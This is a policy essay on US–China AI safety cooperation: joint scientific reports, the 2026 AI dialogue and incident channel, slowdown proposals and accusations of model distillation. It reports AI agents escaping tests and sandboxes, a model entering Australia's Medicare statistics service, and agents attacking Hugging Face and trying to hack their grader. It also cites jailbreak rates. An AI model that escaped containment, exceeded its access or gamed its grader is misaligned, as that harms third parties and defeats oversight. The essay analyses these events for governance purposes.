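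Nuclear engineers needed permission to tell a rival anything, but AI researchers in China and the United States publish much of their safety work. American officials therefore have fewer decisions to make about sharing than their predecessors did. They mainly have to decide whether to share unpublished methods and whether to help China use the published ones.

### The International AI Safety Report

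Chinese and Western scientists already produce several documents together. The largest is the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, how it could cause harm and how well safeguards work. The British government started it after the Bletchley summit, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026. Singer and Munga (2026), who summarise the report, call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far.

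More than 100 experts contributed to an international report on AI safety, and its advisory panel had nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026). One nominee was Chinese, and the writing team included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI (Rismani, McGlynn and colleagues, 2026). The report doesn't endorse any policy, which makes it easier for rival governments to take part but gives them no specific action to take.

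The 2026 edition reached a Chinese audience. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, repeated the report's warnings that AI harms often cross borders and that developers can't recall an open-weight model. The second warning is inconvenient for China, which promotes open models. The newspaper also emphasised the good news for China, including the country's 24.2% share of notable models in 2024 and the report's attention to TC260's safety framework.

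Stephen Clare, one of the lead writers and a co-author of the paper by Siddiqui and colleagues, has described the report's aim as a shared base of evidence. The report has achieved that aim, because an American and a Chinese official can now point to the same summary when they argue about loss of control, and neither has to accept the other government's research. Decisions that either government made because of the report are much harder to find.

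### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus sets out priorities for AI safety research. It came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including people from leading American companies and Chinese universities. It sorts safety research into three groups: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It also identifies areas where competitors would gain from sharing information, as rival aircraft makers do about crashes.

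The 2026 version adds principles such as interruptibility. A shared list of priorities can stop two laboratories from overlooking the same problem, or encourage a funder to pay for neglected work. But the document provides no shared budget or laboratory, so researchers who agree with its priorities, in Beijing or elsewhere, still need another source of salaries and chips.

Singapore's role as a meeting place may be the more important contribution. Singapore has good relations with both countries, and scientists from the two sides can meet there without having to explain a visit to the other's capital.

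### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Safe AI Forum's International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller and more political. They bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, who publish a statement afterwards. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* lists five sessions, from Ditchley in England in 2023 to the latest in London.

The requests became more precise over time. At Ditchley the scientists called for coordinated action on AI risks. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy itself without human approval or deceive its regulators. In Venice that September they recommended research on ways to verify claims about AI systems. In Shanghai in July 2025 they asked governments to require evidence of safety from developers and to set red lines that others could verify.

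Neither Washington nor Beijing has made these red lines binding. Later Chinese documents warn of deception and self-copying, but this doesn't show that the Beijing meeting influenced them, because TC260 had already mentioned both dangers in a standard from February 2024, before the scientists met. The scientists may still have had influence, since some of the Chinese participants advise their government and could have raised the same concerns at home before they signed anything with foreigners.

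The dialogues have probably done the most to create the kind of acquaintance that American and Chinese nuclear experts lacked. They also continued as official American interest declined. According to China Focus, Washington moved away from shared risk management during 2025, and even the international network of AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name. But in March 2026, the Safe AI Forum's researchers met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how their countries regulate frontier models.

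The Singapore meetings, the dialogues and the *International AI Safety Report* rely on some of the same people. Bengio has a leading role in all three, and he is also a co-author of the paper by Bucknall and colleagues. The overlap makes it easier to keep the documents consistent, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three separate groups had reached it. It also leaves the effort dependent on a few scientists, several of whom are near the end of their careers.

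### What to study together

Joint statements are now fairly common, but joint experiments are rare. A useful next project would be a verification contest. An American and a Chinese university could each build a system that records how much computing power a small training run uses, then try to cheat the other's system. Ordinary chips would be enough for a first version, and both teams could publish everything. Well before having to rely on such a system, both governments would learn whether it can detect cheating.

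Researchers in China and the West both need the results of safety research, since neither group knows how to make a very capable agent reliably safe. One side's ignorance harms the other more in some subjects than in others. Better methods for controlling agents would protect people abroad, because an escaped agent can attack computers anywhere. Research on bias in Chinese school software would mostly help Chinese pupils, though foreign scientists might learn something from it.

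Work on verification and common definitions would do little to strengthen a rival. Research on repairing training tasks and detailed tests of AI models' hacking or biology abilities would do more, so each government has good reason to keep that work within the country or share it only with close allies. Mutual recognition of test results would also have to wait until scientists agree on how to run the tests.

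Each side can check the other's claims more easily in research than in most other forms of cooperation. If a Chinese laboratory reports that a new method stops an open-weight model from resisting shutdown, an American laboratory can download the model and repeat the experiment instead of trusting the report. The Americans can't see whether Chinese companies then use the method on their unreleased models, and Chinese scientists have the same problem with OpenAI and Anthropic.

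## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

Chinese and American scientists have met regularly since 2023 to discuss AI safety, but their governments held only one round of official talks on AI before September 2026. That month the two governments agreed to a continuing dialogue and an incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. By early December neither had publicly explained how the channel would work, and there was no sign of the talks both had promised for November.

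### From Geneva to New York

The two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden, and issued no joint statement. The American side said afterwards that it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side said that it had protested against American restrictions. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, attribute the failure to mismatched delegations. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who cared more about foreign policy and chip controls. The mismatch was probably part of the reason, but governments pick delegates to suit what they want to discuss, and Chinese engineers with the same instructions would have raised chip controls too.

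Biden and Xi had more success with a narrower subject. In Lima that November, they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words. Neither had announced any plan to let a computer make that decision, so the promise required little change from them. They also made a vaguer promise to develop military AI prudently, but arranged no inspections to verify either promise.

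Official talks on AI did not resume until 2026. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Trump and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May. Lim and Kok report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that the two sides discussed the idea but did not formalise it, so they probably agreed only in principle.

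Relations were unfriendly in the months that followed. When a reporter asked on 7 September whether talks would take place within weeks, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman said only that the two sides were in communication about AI, Xinhua reported. At about the same time, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026).

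On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, in New York. He told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and might meet again in about two months. He also said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

China's commerce ministry confirmed four days later that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of the eighth round of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This arrangement helps because Bessent and He deal with each other often and have their presidents' attention. But it also puts AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs, so either side may be tempted to offer safety measures only in exchange for trade concessions.

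### The September agreement and the missing November round

Trump and Xi met in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last night, the White House released a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China announced both the next day, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

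Both announcements promised another round by the end of November, but neither gave a date. According to the financial news site Wallstreetcn, a reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokeswoman on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She told him to ask the responsible department, but did not name it.

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also described a direct channel for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He warned against illusions about the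 two countries' differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

A week later the governments still had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI, among other topics, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. As of early December, there was no public report that the separate round of AI talks had taken place.

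Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as the November exchange. The Shenzhen meeting would be a poor substitute, since two presidents can't compare testing methods in a meeting that also covers trade and Taiwan. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, for the fourth time in 2026, which gives their officials another deadline.

### Two accounts of one agreement

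The two governments have described their agreement separately, so comparing their accounts is the best way to see what they agreed on.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents"; Bessent adds prompt alerts about serious incidents involving a country's own models | For AI-related incidents |
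| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | Not listed |
| Human control | Bessent: a human must be involved in any major military operation | Xi: AI should always remain under human control |

The accounts agree on the dialogue, its general subject, its timing and the existence of a channel, which is good evidence that both governments accepted all four.

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, although the term usually means AI that far surpasses people. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but Xinhua and China's foreign ministry continued to write "artificial intelligence".

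The term "super intelligence" could matter if officials argue over what they promised to report. Suppose an old, fairly simple AI program shuts down part of a power grid near a border. Most people would call that an AI incident, but an American official might say it had nothing to do with super intelligence. The Chinese side could then accuse American officials of hiding an incident they never thought they had to report.

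Testing appears only in the American account. China may not object to discussing it, since its regulators already require tests of public AI services, and the head of the Shanghai AI Lab has proposed that countries recognise one another's test results. But Bessent was describing what he expected to discuss, and China has not publicly agreed to discuss it. Xiao criticises Beijing for failing to set out its own agenda and objectives, which has left the United States to propose many of the items.

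### Humans in military decisions

The accounts differ most on weapons. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

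Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's summary of the same meeting, mentions no military agreement. Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. He had used almost the same words about AI in general at a Shanghai conference in July, so his remarks at the meeting do little to confirm Bessent's account.

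China's official summary is short and may simply have omitted the agreement, but China did include the 2024 nuclear commitment in its account of the Lima meeting. Its silence this time suggests that the leaders agreed on something less definite than Bessent described, or that China did not want to be held to it in public. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, it is safer to treat it as one side's account of a conversation.

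Even if confirmed, Bessent's rule could be read in more than one way. Suppose a commander approves an operation at dawn, and a swarm of drones then chooses and attacks targets until dusk. The commander could claim to have kept the rule because a human was involved in launching the operation. Under a stricter reading, someone would have to approve every strike. The nuclear commitment is clearer because it concerns a single decision that a country's leader would have to make.

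Both promises are hard to check. An outsider who sees a missile hit a ship can't tell whether an officer or a program chose the target. The promises may still help people in each military who want to keep humans in charge, because they can cite their president's promise when someone proposes otherwise.

### Where to negotiate

China and the United States also disagree about where countries should make rules for AI. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation argued that the United Nations should be the main forum. China has since launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Some people in Washington see it as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains.

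The Trump administration rejects global rules on AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. The administration prefers to work with countries it chooses, and nine of them reportedly joined the United States in signing a declaration on AI shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. When asked about the declaration on 16 November, China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive "small circles" and to dividing countries by ideology, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

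Each country's position serves its own interests. China can expect support from many developing countries at the UN, where every member of the General Assembly has one vote. The United States has more influence among its allies and over frontier AI companies, and it has less to gain from a forum in which others could outvote it. The disagreement has hardened since 2024, when each country co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI.

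The two governments still talk to each other despite the dispute, and a channel between two countries doesn't need a UN vote. But the dispute makes the channel harder to extend to other countries, because Washington would probably not route warnings through WAICO, and Beijing would not join a network of American allies. An agent that escapes from an American or Chinese company could turn up in any country, and a third country has no hotline to call.

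### How an incident channel would work

An incident channel needs people at each end, a rule about what to report, an agreed form for the message, and some duty to reply. Countries already have such a system for nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing for days. Governments then negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and China and the United States both belong to it.

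| | Nuclear convention | AI incident channel, as far as the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Points of contact | Each country names a contact who is always available | Not announced |
| Threshold | A release that may cross a border and affect another country's radiological safety | "Serious" incidents, with no definition |
| Message | Time, place, likely cause and the nature of the release | Not announced |
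| Reply | The sender answers requests for more information promptly, as far as it can | Not announced |

The public therefore knows very little about the channel beyond the plan to create it and its rough purpose. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it or what either side should do after an alert. In his 10 November speech, Bessent talked about setting up the channel, so it was probably not yet working.

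To see what the missing parts would do, suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters the computers of a Chinese port. The port's engineers see an intruder using American IP addresses and would probably first suspect an American intelligence agency. A good warning would tell them when the agent escaped, which addresses it used, what traces it leaves, whether the company has stopped it and whom to call. They could check these details against their own records and cut the agent off.

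The details also make the channel harder to abuse. A government whose spies had been caught in the port's computers might use the channel to claim that the operation was an accident. That claim would be hard to sustain if the message had to include facts that the port's engineers could check, or if it was supposed to arrive before they had found the intruder.

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worries that the two countries lack common criteria for deciding when an incident warrants notice and how to respond. He argues, as EconoTimes reports, that one side could misread a technical event as an attack. A channel with no agreed threshold for reporting could even add to the danger. If Chinese officials expect to hear about every serious escape, they may take an unannounced intrusion as proof of hostile intent, when the Americans had thought it too small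 to report.

Xiao suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could grow into a fuller system for crises. Both governments would need to choose these agencies carefully. The Treasury has led the American side of the talks, but its officials would have trouble assessing an incident involving an escaped AI agent. The relevant technical expertise is at CAISI for models and CISA for networks. In China, the CAC supervises AI services, while the commerce ministry speaks for the trade talks in which the AI dialogue began. The person on duty needs to be able to reach, at any hour, both an engineer and someone with the authority to send a message to a rival government.

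### The Medicare incident as a test

A real case shows how much depends on the threshold. In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. This seems to be the breach of a government health portal that Australia announced in September.

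If the model had entered a similar Chinese service, would the United States have had to warn China? The answer changes with the rule:

- **Incidents that threaten national security.** Bessent used this description in New York in September. Under this rule the breach would probably not count, because the model reached a statistics service and apparently no patients' records.
- **Serious incidents.** Bessent used this broader phrase in November. The damage was small, but a model had entered a foreign government's computers without permission, so officials could reasonably disagree.
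- **Incidents that the other side could mistake for an attack.** The breach would count, because Chinese officials who found an American company's program inside a government service would have good reason to suspect a spy.

The last rule fits the channel's purpose best, since Bessent says he wants to prevent misunderstanding. The rule would need a limit, because internet-connected computers receive hostile or faulty traffic all day. The two sides could restrict it to cases where an agent gets into a government system or critical infrastructure.

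Under any rule, OpenAI would be the first to decide whether to report an escape. The American government can't warn China about an escape it hasn't heard of, and nothing either government has published about the channel requires companies to report one. California's SB 53 would probably not have covered the Medicare breach as a loss of control, because the law counts only incidents that cause death or injury. Its usual 15-day deadline would also be far too slow for a warning meant to prevent a crisis.

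If OpenAI did tell federal officials, someone would have to decide whether to inform China, and neither government has said who. An intelligence agency might object that the message would reveal how the agent got in. A trade official might prefer to wait until after a summit.

The same questions arise in reverse if a Chinese company's agent enters the American Medicare system. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours, much sooner than California requires. But those rules mainly cover harm to networks in China, so it is less clear whether a company must report damage its agent does abroad. Its employees might also hesitate to tell the CAC something that could embarrass the state.

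Bessent spoke of each country reporting incidents involving its own models, but open-weight models also make that difficult. If a criminal in Brazil uses a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 to attack an American hospital, the incident involves a Chinese model, but Moonshot can't see it and Beijing has nothing to report. It would make more sense for each government to report on systems that its own companies or agencies operate, and for the victim's government to use the channel to ask for help with other incidents.

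### Would anyone send a warning, or answer one?

Past crises support the sceptics. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists, in what the United States called an accident. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The two countries had agreed on a hotline between their leaders a year earlier, but President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for about a week. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

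The telephones worked in both cases, but Chinese leaders were angry and had reason not to talk, since taking the call could have looked like accepting an apology. A message between technical staff may be easier to accept, because an engineer can read a list of addresses without appearing to accept an apology. But a government that wants to show its anger could also order its technical staff not to reply.

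Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. On the hotline set up in 1963, American and Soviet operators sent each other test messages every hour, so both sides knew that the line worked and that someone was there. The AI channel could likewise carry regular tests and reports of small incidents. If one side then didn't answer during a crisis, the other could at least tell that the silence was deliberate.

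A second objection is that the plan leaves out companies, although they run the models. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who studies AI governance, told Lim and Kok that competition would hardly change, because companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage. He agreed that the channel would be easy to set up but doubted that the governments would use it effectively. Each government could largely close the gap on its own by requiring its developers to report escapes within a day.

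The fear of revealing weakness is harder to remove. A rival that receives a warning learns that a company has lost control of its agent, and perhaps also what the agent can do and which defences it got past. Chinese officials might use an American warning to argue that American models are unsafe, and American officials could use a Chinese warning the same way.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, answered some of this well when he told Lim and Kok that the channel does not require strategic trust, only recognition that both sides are vulnerable. Diplomats call such a channel a confidence-building measure, meaning a modest arrangement, such as notification, that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. A warning about an escaped agent fits well because the receiver can test it and loses little if it is false.

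Sun's argument is stronger for receiving warnings than for sending them. A government that sends a warning has to expect that the other side will not exploit it too badly. Suppose admitting an escape would do a government 5 points of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, while a victim that mistook the escape for an attack would do it 100 points of harm. If the chance of such a mistake is 10%, the expected harm from silence is 10 points, so the government should send the warning. If the chance is 2%, the expected harm is only 2 points, and the government will be tempted to say nothing. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that governments will mostly report escapes that the other side is likely to discover anyway.

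A channel limited to those cases would still be useful, because they are the ones most likely to start a crisis. It would do less to help engineers learn from failures that nobody outside the company noticed.

Reporting on its own country's models, rather than the other side's, also helps a government avoid quarrels, because it has less reason to invent faults in domestic products. Xiao describes how China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its employees from using the model. Washington could easily see such an announcement as commercial warfare, much as Chinese officials complain of false test reports about foreign models.

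### What the dialogue is for

The channel is for emergencies. People who want a regular dialogue as well have different ideas of what it should achieve.

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel", because each country would act for its own reasons. He expects the most important decisions to come from within each country, and would treat a binding agreement as a bonus. Officials would share information about selected threats and learn how seriously the other side takes the problem. Sheehan argues that talks often make clear whether the other side has thought hard about a risk, though he does not think an American should believe a Chinese official who claims to be testing for it. Without such contact, leaders on both sides will assume their rival is ignoring safety, and will feel more pressure to do the same.

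A specialist can usually tell whether another specialist has done the work. But a government may have excellent experts and ignore them, and American visitors to a Chinese laboratory would not learn whether its advice reaches the people who approve a release. Chinese visitors to CAISI, which also can't block a release, would face the same problem.

Xiao wants the dialogue to address shared risks directly, and sorts them into the three groups that the *International AI Safety Report* uses. Misuse by terrorists and criminals offers the clearest opportunity for cooperation. The two governments could discuss which infrastructure to protect from AI-assisted cyberattacks, or draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable uses. For malfunctions, Xiao proposes a joint technical group that would meet regularly to compare methods of testing and reporting. Broader effects on society, such as those on children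 and jobs, may be the least sensitive subject and therefore the easiest one on which to show goodwill.

However, protecting children from chatbots, the easiest subject to start with, is a problem each country can solve at home. An agreement on it could give both presidents something to announce while the officials who deal with escaped agents are still waiting to meet. Xiao's proposals on misuse and malfunctions would do more, because one country's failure in either area can harm the other.

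Sheehan and Xiao also disagree about how far the dialogue can be separated from the wider rivalry. Sheehan says Americans should walk away if China offers safety measures only in return for chips. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Some meetings have gone ahead despite restrictions and accusations. The New York talks took place 12 days after American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models, and the leaders met in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. But the dialogue's own November round apparently did not take place, and outsiders can't tell whether the restrictions were the reason.

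Knight and Singer argue that talks are only as valuable as the technical ability each side brings. They want China to invest more in testing for catastrophic risks. They cite an American government finding that standard jailbreaks got harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. They would bring in experts close to government but outside it, such as members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, and ask Britain to help when US–China relations are bad.

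Under their rule, the two countries would share how to run a test but keep its contents secret. For instance, to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, scientists sometimes give volunteers a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. The countries could compare laboratory safety rules and the choice of harmless substitute, but would not reveal the questions that got the most help out of the model. They could also discuss filters and other safeguards outside a model, but not methods that require access to its inner workings.

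On this view, the New York talks may have repeated part of the mistake made in Geneva. An economic official led each delegation, and the public accounts name no technical experts, though the delegation leaders were better matched than in 2024. Kyle Chan of Brookings also thinks that cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but he warns that distrust may hinder this.

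Critics of holding an AI dialogue at all can point to the US–China agreement on hacking of September 2015. Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies, and they set up high-level talks on cybercrime and a hotline for problems that arose. American security firms saw less Chinese hacking for a while, but in late 2018 a senior NSA official said China had broken the agreement. Critics may therefore expect an AI dialogue to restrict the United States, give Chinese officials a close look at American testing methods and change little about China's behaviour.

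The precedent is a strong argument against relying on promises that are hard to check, such as the one on military AI. It is a weaker argument against an exchange of warnings, which binds neither side to slow down. Critics are also right to worry about what American experts might reveal. But refusing to meet would also keep Americans from learning what Chinese testers know, so it is better to choose the subjects carefully, as Knight and Singer try to do.

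### How far the governments can go

The two governments started with AI incidents, rather than an issue such as labels on AI-generated images, because a failure in either country can harm the other. An American AI agent has already entered a foreign government's system. China has disclosed no comparable case, but MiniMax's M4 has escaped its sandbox, so Chinese officials have reason to prepare to send warnings as well as receive them.

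A short warning would hardly strengthen a rival, because the sender can describe the traces the agent left and omit the software flaw it used, at least until someone fixes it. Sharing methods for testing models before release is riskier, because some methods for finding dangerous abilities also help to build them. Limits on military AI would not give away any technology, but each side may fear losing an advantage if it alone obeys them.

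A government can easily check a warning it receives, but it is almost impossible for it to detect that the other side has withheld one. Some concealed incidents will come to light later, when victims find traces in their own systems, and the risk of discovery gives both governments some reason to be honest. No comparable check exists for the promise on military decisions that Bessent described.

The two governments could make progress without settling any of the harder subjects. They could announce which office answers the incident line, agree on a one-page incident form, and run a drill of a simulated AI escape with a company from each country. None of this would require either government to reveal secrets or trust the other's stated intentions.

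## Proposals to slow down, chip controls and copied models

Developing frontier models more slowly might prevent some accidents, and the heads of leading American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. Companies in China and the United States feel pushed to move fast because their competitors do, so each country's companies add to the pressure on the other's. But neither government has agreed to slow down, and disputes over chips and copied models have made an agreement harder to reach.

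### Amodei's proposal

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, because those tools did not yet exist.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a fuller plan on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors, so their abilities may grow faster than anyone can learn to control them. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months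 a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet.

He does not want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
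2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need their governments' help, because the law makes some agreements between competitors difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating.

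His plan lets democracies slow down only by as much as they lead China (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). Suppose Chinese models are eight months behind American ones, as CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro to be. If American companies halve their pace and Chinese companies keep theirs, the lead disappears after 16 months. In that time, American companies will have made eight months of progress and gained eight months for safety work. To gain the year or two that Amodei wants, they would need a longer lead or China's agreement.

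Amodei therefore asked Washington to protect the lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants the US government to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres outside China.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up from November, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He proposes American legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. He still wants coordination with China and strict chip controls.

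### Rejection in Beijing and Washington

Two days after the September essay, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", although Amodei does not speak for the American government.

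Trump rejected the idea too. On 13 September he played down calls for his administration to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi spoke later that day about keeping AI under human control but did not propose a slowdown.

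Beijing objected that the plan was a way to contain China, while Trump did not want the government to slow AI at all. An offer without the chip restrictions might have interested Beijing, but it would not have answered Trump's objection.

The *Global Times* also interviewed three Chinese researchers, who all broadly sided with their government. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. But a state-run newspaper chooses whom it quotes, so these interviews show little about the range of Chinese opinion.

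Some Chinese experts differ from their government. Xiao has criticised Beijing for arriving at AI talks without its own agenda. Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety have asked governments for red lines that others can verify, which Beijing has not accepted. The computer scientists at Peking University who warned of an "intelligence explosion" share one of Amodei's main fears. These views don't amount to support for Amodei's plan, because a Chinese scientist can want a slowdown and still object to one that keeps China behind.

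Xiao's point about competition also applies more widely. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman joined the call to slow down. Roytburg notes that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the testing and verification demands that Anthropic and OpenAI support. That is a good reason for others to help write the rules, but a weaker reason to dismiss the warning, because a slowdown would also delay those companies' products.

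### Two games

Whether restraint makes sense depends on what each side expects to gain by racing, as two small games show. In both, each side chooses to slow down or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are only illustrative and show how good each result is for the side choosing.

| Your choice | The other side slows | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in the "shared danger" game | 3 | 2 |
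| Race, in the "winner's prize" game | 5 | 2 |

In the shared danger game, racing alone is worse than slowing together, because an accident could hurt the winner too. Let *p* be the chance that the other side slows. Slowing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. Two governments that both prefer slowing together may therefore still race if each thinks there is only an even chance that the other will slow, a problem that reassurance alone could solve.

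In the winner's prize game, a side that races alone gets 5. Racing is better whether the other side slows down (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0), so reassuring a government that its rival will slow down does not give it a reason to do the same. Both sides end up with 2, although they could have had 4 if both had slowed down.

To judge which game is closer to reality, it would help to know how likely racing is to cause a disaster that harms both countries, how much power a lead would give the winner, and whether the loser could catch up. Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" describes the winner's prize game. The agents that escaped from American companies in 2026 are evidence for the shared danger game, though none caused a disaster.

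The lead has been fairly short, averaging seven months since 2023, which makes it less valuable than a permanent one. That could change if AI systems start to build their own successors, the development that worries Amodei most. A company with a small lead might then pull away from everyone else, which would increase the temptation to race. Its models would also be harder to control, which strengthens the case for slowing down.

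The games also leave out the option, which real governments and companies have, to slow down a little, watch what happens and adjust. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, Altman told the UN Security Council that his company had slowed down before and would do so again. Slowing alone for 11 days clearly did not ruin OpenAI, but this is weak evidence about what slowing alone for a year would do.

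### Accusations of copying

Four days before Amodei's essay appeared, the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, for example about programming, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can cost far less than working out how to produce such answers independently.

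Castillo and Chan report that the agencies described the Chinese efforts as "aggressive, malicious". China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. It also accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly.

Distillation is common, as the ministry says, and it is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competing ones, and a company that evades those limits is not just following industry practice. The dispute is partly about how much the copying matters. Reuters reported in November that one American official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

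The answer matters for a slowdown as well as for commerce. *America First*, an essay on slowing down without China, argues that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model and so may be able to set the pace alone. If Chinese developers mostly copy American models, they will have less to copy when American companies slow down, and the American lead would last longer than the 16 months in the earlier example. American officials cannot easily argue both that China depends on copying and that it would race ahead if the United States slowed down.

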